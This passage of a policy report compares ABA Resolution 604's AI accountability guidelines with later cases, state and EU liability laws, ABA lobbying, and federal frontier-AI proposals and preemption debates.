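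### Air Canada's chatbot and California's AB 316

Later law is consistent with parts of guideline 2, but there is no evidence that the resolution influenced it. The closest match is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares. It replied that passengers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. The airline's web page did not allow applications after travel, and Air Canada refused the refund.

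Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers wrote that this "in effect" treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". That description was Rivers's, though news reports later attributed the phrase "separate legal entity" to Air Canada. He found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate and ordered it to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

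Rivers applied the same standard as guideline 2 and was clearer about proof. Moffatt had to show that each part of the claim was more likely true than not. However, Air Canada submitted no evidence of what the reduced fare would have been, and Rivers inferred that such evidence would not have helped the airline. Such inferences can help a claimant who lacks the company's records, while the burden of proof stays with the claimant. Courts elsewhere do not have to follow the decision.

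California has turned the sponsors' point about algorithms into law. Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026 and codified as *Civil Code section 1714.46*, bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The triage hospital could not argue that the tool acted alone, but it could show that a nurse had checked the decision or that the vendor had hidden a known error.

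Those protections address the concern of the trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce that an earlier version would keep out relevant evidence about an AI system. The law is clearer than guideline 2 about whom it covers, and it binds courts. But its practical effect may be small, because the California Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had won with the banned argument, and plaintiffs must still prove every element of their case. The ABA was not among the bill's listed supporters.

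### Colorado's retreat from a duty of care

Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have gone further than California by requiring developers and users of high-risk AI to take reasonable care against discrimination. Lawmakers postponed the Act from February to June 2026, as Lowenstein Sandler recounts, and then replaced it before it took effect. The AI company xAI had sued to block the Act, and the state's attorney general had agreed to delay enforcement, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

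The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, although xAI's lawsuit could delay it. It drops the duty of care and the required risk assessments, and instead requires notices, documentation and a chance for people to ask for human review. It creates no new right for individuals to sue.

The new law does address how to divide fault, which guideline 2 leaves open. If the applicant rejected by the retailer's résumé software sued under Colorado's existing discrimination law, the court would allocate fault between the retailer and the vendor according to each one's share in the violation. The vendor would be liable only if the retailer had used the software in a way the vendor intended, marketed or otherwise provided for. Neither could use a contract to make the other pay for its own discrimination, and using software would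 not be a defense.

Colorado's law also treats component suppliers differently than footnote 28 does. A supplier does not count as a developer if someone builds its component into a decision-making system without the supplier's actual knowledge. A model company that knows about the use could therefore have duties even if its model has no defect. But the law would do little for the triage patients, because it exempts most hospitals from its main requirements except in employment decisions.

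### Strict liability in the European Union

The European Union has chosen a different rule from guideline 2 for many injuries. Under its revised Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer is liable for injuries caused by a defective product even if it took reasonable care. The directive extends this strict liability to stand-alone software, as Gibson Dunn's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains, and treats AI developers as manufacturers. Member states must change their national laws by 9 December 2026, and the directive covers products placed on the market after that date, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *The New EU Product Liability Reform* (2026).

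The injured person must still show a defect. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* describes a defective product as one that lacks the safety people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Nobody is entitled to expect perfect triage, so the tool's maker would not automatically owe the remaining $400,000. Any patients injured by mistakes that even a tool without a defect would make might still go without compensation.

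The directive also makes the manufacturer of a defective component liable. This is compatible with footnote 28, which protects only components without defects, but courts still have the same problem of deciding whether a general-purpose model is defective. New disclosure duties for litigants should make it easier for injured people to get evidence.

Strict liability does not always protect people more than negligence does. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), the directive makes a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand liable without fault for injuries to people, but not for lost money. Moffatt lost only money, so he would need another legal basis, such as the negligence claim that succeeded in Canada.

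The EU considered a separate AI Liability Directive but withdrew the proposal. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discussed the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, including the difficulty of assigning responsibility among the companies that build, adapt and use an AI system. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that by late October 2026, EU lawmakers were split over whether to bring AI liability rules back.

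## What did the ABA do with the resolution, and how does it compare with federal AI policy?

Besides suggesting amicus briefs, the sponsors planned to work with the ABA's lobbying arm, the Governmental Affairs Office, to send Resolution 604 to members of Congress and state legislators. They also wanted to send it to executives of companies that make or use AI. On the form attached to the report, they listed the policy's direct and indirect costs as "None".

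The resolution's sponsors listed related legislation: an annual defense law, a bill to train federal purchasing staff about AI, and AI measures in at least 17 states. They did not ask the ABA to support any of it, so the ABA's lobbyists had a policy with no funding or bill attached. Most of the ABA's documented work on AI since then has been educational.

### Education for lawyers and Congress

In August 2023 the ABA set up the Task Force on Law and Artificial Intelligence, chaired by Lucy Thomson, who had presented Resolution 604. The new task force was separate from the Cybersecurity Legal Task Force.

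The AI Task Force published two annual reports and a book, ran a series of webinars, and surveyed the use of AI in legal education, according to Canadian Lawyer's *American Bar Association’s AI Task Force concludes work with new report*. In the final report, William Bay, the ABA's president in 2024–25, described the task force's job as examining what AI could do for "efficiency, access to justice, and client service", as well as its ethical, regulatory and societal challenges. Much of this work was closer to Resolution 112, the 2019 policy on AI in legal practice, than to Resolution 604.

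The AI Task Force also spoke to Congress through an ABA panel on Capitol Hill on 23 May 2024, "AI in the Legal Profession: Crash Course for Congress" (*ABA Panel Briefs Congressional Staff on Artificial Intelligence*). The audience was congressional staff and Washington-area lawyers, according to the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *The ABA presents a ‘crash course’ panel to Congress on AI*. One of the six panelists was Harvey Rishikof, a former chair of the Standing Committee on Law and National Security, which had co-sponsored Resolution 604.

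The Governmental Affairs Office listed the briefing's topics in a 2026 ABA Journal column, *As AI transforms the landscape, the ABA provides trusted guidance*. They were generative AI, data privacy, security risks and the effect of AI on the legal system, but not liability for injuries. In 2025 the AI Task Force joined the Standing Committee, the Cybersecurity Legal Task Force and the ABA's Center for Innovation in a webinar for congressional offices on deepfakes. Speakers may well have mentioned the three guidelines at either event, since several of the resolution's sponsors were involved, but the column does not mention it.

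The AI Task Force released its last report in December 2025 and then closed. The Center for Innovation took over as the ABA's central source of AI guidance. The Cybersecurity Legal Task Force still exists. In Law360's *ABA Cyber Task Force Co-Chair Eyes AI Education Boost*, its incoming co-chair said the task force was well placed to help lawyers protect client data and use AI tools effectively.

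### Has the ABA lobbied for the guidelines?

In the 2026 column, the Governmental Affairs Office added the word "meaningful" to guideline 1 and left out the clause addressed to lawmakers and regulators. It described only a policy "urging organizations" to act, even though the article was about influencing Congress.

The column names only one AI bill that the ABA supports, the NO FAKES Act of 2025. The bill covers digital replicas, which are realistic AI copies of a person's voice or likeness, and would make companies and individuals liable for distributing a replica they knew the person had not authorized. The ABA's support rests on a separate policy that its House of Delegates adopted in 2025. The bill went to the judiciary committees of both chambers of Congress, and a Senate subcommittee held a related hearing on deepfakes in May 2025.

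The NO FAKES Act has a different standard of fault from guideline 2. Suppose a music service publishes a fake recording of a singer without checking whether she agreed to it. The service could be accountable under guideline 2 because it took no reasonable measures to prevent the harm, but under the bill, as the column describes it, the singer would have to show that the service acted knowingly. The ABA's support for the bill is therefore poor evidence that the ABA is promoting guideline 2.

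The Governmental Affairs Office's reviews of its own work also list no successes on AI. The ABA Journal's *11 ABA advocacy wins from the 118th Congress* (2025) covers 2023 and 2024, and *ABA Advocacy* (2026) covers 2025. Their subjects include legal aid funding, threats against judges and law firms' taxes. Because these reviews list successes, they could omit unsuccessful lobbying on AI.

The first review also includes examples of lobbying on House policies. On 10 March 2023, about a month after the vote on Resolution 604, the ABA's president wrote to the U.S. Sentencing Commission about reducing some federal sentences and cited principles on mass incarceration that the ABA had recently adopted. That month, the president also wrote to the Food and Drug Administration about blood donation, relying on a policy from 2017.

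A suitable occasion for a letter on AI came in April 2023, when the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, published 34 questions on AI accountability (NTIA, *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy*, 2024). NTIA (2023) asked how outsiders could be assured that AI systems were "legal, effective, ethical, safe, and otherwise trustworthy", and set a 12 June deadline for comments. It received roughly 1,447, according to the Benton Institute's *NTIA Receives More Than 1,400 Comments on AI Accountability Policy* (2023).

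Web searches found no ABA comment among the comments to NTIA, but they did not cover every comment individually and could have missed one. The ABA's list of *Letters & Testimony* shows that it wrote to NTIA during the comment period, but about the personal information of people who register .us web addresses. One of the ABA's sections could also have commented in its own name, as the Science and Technology Law Section did to NIST in 2019.

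It is unclear whether the ABA has used the resolution in an amicus brief. The 2026 column doesn't mention one, but it is about Congress and the executive branch. Only a search of court filings could settle the question.

### Federal policy from the Blueprint to NTIA's report

The sponsors cited two nonbinding federal documents that were new when the ABA House of Delegates voted: the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, published in October 2022, and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, released in January 2023.

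The sponsors list all five of the Blueprint's principles. The last is "human alternatives, consideration, and fallback", which means that people should be able to reach a human instead of the automated system. This would help a rejected job applicant more than guideline 1 does, because she could ask for a human to consider her application.

The sponsors also quote a White House passage on the rights people might expect, including "freedom from being subjected to AI that hasn't been carefully audited". They present it as an explanation of the Blueprint, but two White House science officials, Eric Lander and Alondra Nelson, published it a year before the Blueprint came out. The sponsors cited both this passage and New York City's audit requirement for hiring software, but left audits out of the guidelines.

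President Biden's Executive Order 14110 followed on 30 October 2023. It assigned NIST work on testing and evaluating AI and required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

NTIA's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024), published while the order was still in force, described accountability as a chain. Developers disclose and document what they have done, independent evaluators use that information to test the system, and then regulators, courts or customers impose consequences.

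Guideline 3 of Resolution 604 covers documentation and guideline 2 covers consequences, but the resolution does not provide for independent evaluation between the two. A vendor of hiring software could write in its files that its product treats men and women equally, and no outsider would need to check the claim until a rejected applicant sued, by which time the software might have scored thousands of people.

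Goodman recommended that federal agencies require independent evaluations of high-risk systems where needed. The report also suggested that the government keep registries of high-risk uses, harmful incidents and audits. It was less definite on liability, asking agencies to work with interested parties on how existing rules apply to AI and whether they need additions. One aim was to determine who is responsible at each stage between the developer and the final user, a question that guideline 2 also leaves open.

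The vocabulary these documents share with the resolution is weak evidence that it influenced them, because the sponsors took much of that vocabulary from NIST, the White House and the Defense Department. Better evidence would be a federal document that cites the resolution or copies one of its unusual phrases, such as "mitigate against that harm or injury".

### The White House Accord and three bills

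Federal policy in late 2026 is mostly about the companies that build the most capable models. On 29 September, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained that November in *What's In A Name?*.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report of December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

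Members of Congress have also put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, the most advanced models. None was law as of 4 December 2026, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in Transformer. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of models, and let the government block dangerous ones. Representative Lori Trahan proposed the FRONTIER Act, and Senator Adam Schiff proposed the MONITOR Act. The third, the SAFE AI Act, is still a discussion draft, with one Republican backer.

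| | Human oversight | Accountability for harm | Documentation and checks | Voluntary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 604 | Developers keep systems under human control | Responsible people and organizations, unless they took reasonable measures | Developers document key decisions | Yes |
| White House Accord | Companies form internal safety teams | None reported | Outside auditors; standards for internal controls to come | Yes |
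| FRONTIER Act | Government could block dangerous models | None reported | Evaluations | No, but it sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Government would have to approve advanced models before release | None reported | Evaluations | No |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government could block models and limit how fast capabilities grow | Developers liable for models' unintended actions against third parties | Government evaluators inside companies | No |

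The resolution does not call for a regulator, audits or any form of approval before release. It also does not treat the most capable models separately, though the sponsors could fairly answer that few American policymakers did in February 2023.

Human oversight also has a different meaning in the bills. Guideline 1 leaves control of a system with the organization that builds or runs it, while the bills would let a government official overrule that organization and keep a model off the market. The official would have less reason than the developer to favor a profitable release, but would also know less about the system. This is presumably why the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies.

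The SAFE AI Act comes closest to guideline 2 because it deals with who pays for harm. It focuses on a model's unintended actions, for which negligence is hard to prove because the developer can argue that nobody could have foreseen them. The draft would be stricter than guideline 2 only if a developer could not escape liability by showing that it took reasonable care. Even if Congress passed the draft soon, most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

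The resolution is still broader than any of the bills in one useful way. If a retailer rejects applicants with a simple scoring program, neither the retailer nor its vendor is building frontier AI. Rules for frontier models would probably do nothing for the woman who applied to manage the warehouse, but all three of the resolution's guidelines apply to her case. A legislature could sensibly adopt both kinds of rule.

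### Should Congress override state laws?

The hardest political dispute has been over preemption, or whether federal law should override state law. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the moratorium, according to Advocate Magazine's *AAJ lobbyists successfully fought tax on litigation funding*, which called it an "AI liability moratorium". State lawmakers and attorneys general from both parties had campaigned against the moratorium, according to Insurance Journal's *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws* (2025).

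The idea returned within months. Trump called for "one Federal Standard" in November 2025, and in December he issued an executive order aimed at creating a "minimally burdensome" national standard. Thirty-six state attorneys general had already sent Congress a letter asking it to reject another moratorium, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban* (2025).

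In June 2026, Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would preempt state laws for three years. The Washington Legal Foundation's commentary blog (WLF, 2026) argued that preemption would need a bipartisan compromise even with all three branches of the federal government involved. Trahan's FRONTIER Act, as revised by December, would leave stronger state laws in place, as would the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI draft.

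Supporters and opponents of federal preemption could both cite Resolution 604. The House of Delegates urged Congress to follow the guidelines, so supporters could say that one federal law would apply them nationwide. But the House also urged state legislatures and regulators to follow them, and opponents could reply that states cannot do so if Congress bars them from regulating AI.

An opponent of federal preemption who cites the resolution has the better argument against a moratorium like the one proposed in 2025, which would have restrained the states without putting the guidelines into federal law. The resolution gives much less support for opposing a federal statute that adopted all three guidelines and preempted weaker or conflicting state rules. The ABA House of Delegates did not say whether states should be free to go further than Congress.

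A web search found no ABA position on preempting state AI laws in general. The ABA evidently accepts preemption in some cases, because the NO FAKES Act would override future state laws on digital replicas. It is more protective of state authority over lawyers. The Federalist Society's *ABA Approves Priorities for 118th Congress* (2023) reported that the ABA's priorities for 2023 and 2024 included vigorous opposition to measures that would undermine state supreme courts' authority to regulate lawyers. Neither position is much evidence of who the ABA thinks should regulate other uses of AI, such as a hospital's triage software.

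### The ABA's priorities for the next Congress

The ABA adopted those priorities at the same meeting as Resolution 604. They fell into ten categories, including cybersecurity, legal education and access to legal services, but not AI. The same ten appear on the ABA's undated list of current priorities. Its Board chooses priorities using nine criteria, including importance to the practice of law, lawyers' expertise on the issue, and the potential for achievement. Liability for AI should do well on expertise, since lawyers work with liability rules every day. It would have done badly on potential for achievement in recent years, when Congress passed little on AI.

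The ABA is revising its advocacy agenda. According to the ABA Journal's *Help set the ABA’s new advocacy agenda in D.C* (2026), it asked members from 6 November to 4 December 2026 to rank issues tied to its current priorities and policies, then suggest others. If the ranked issues follow the ten categories, AI would not have its own category, and members who care about it would have to raise it under cybersecurity or in the open questions.

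The new Congress convenes in early January 2027, with Democrats in control of both chambers. Bills that have not passed by then expire, so the sponsors of the NO FAKES Act and the frontier AI proposals would have to reintroduce them. The ABA would not need a new vote to lobby for the three guidelines in any of those bills. Its 2023 letter on blood donation, for example, relied on a policy that was about six years old.
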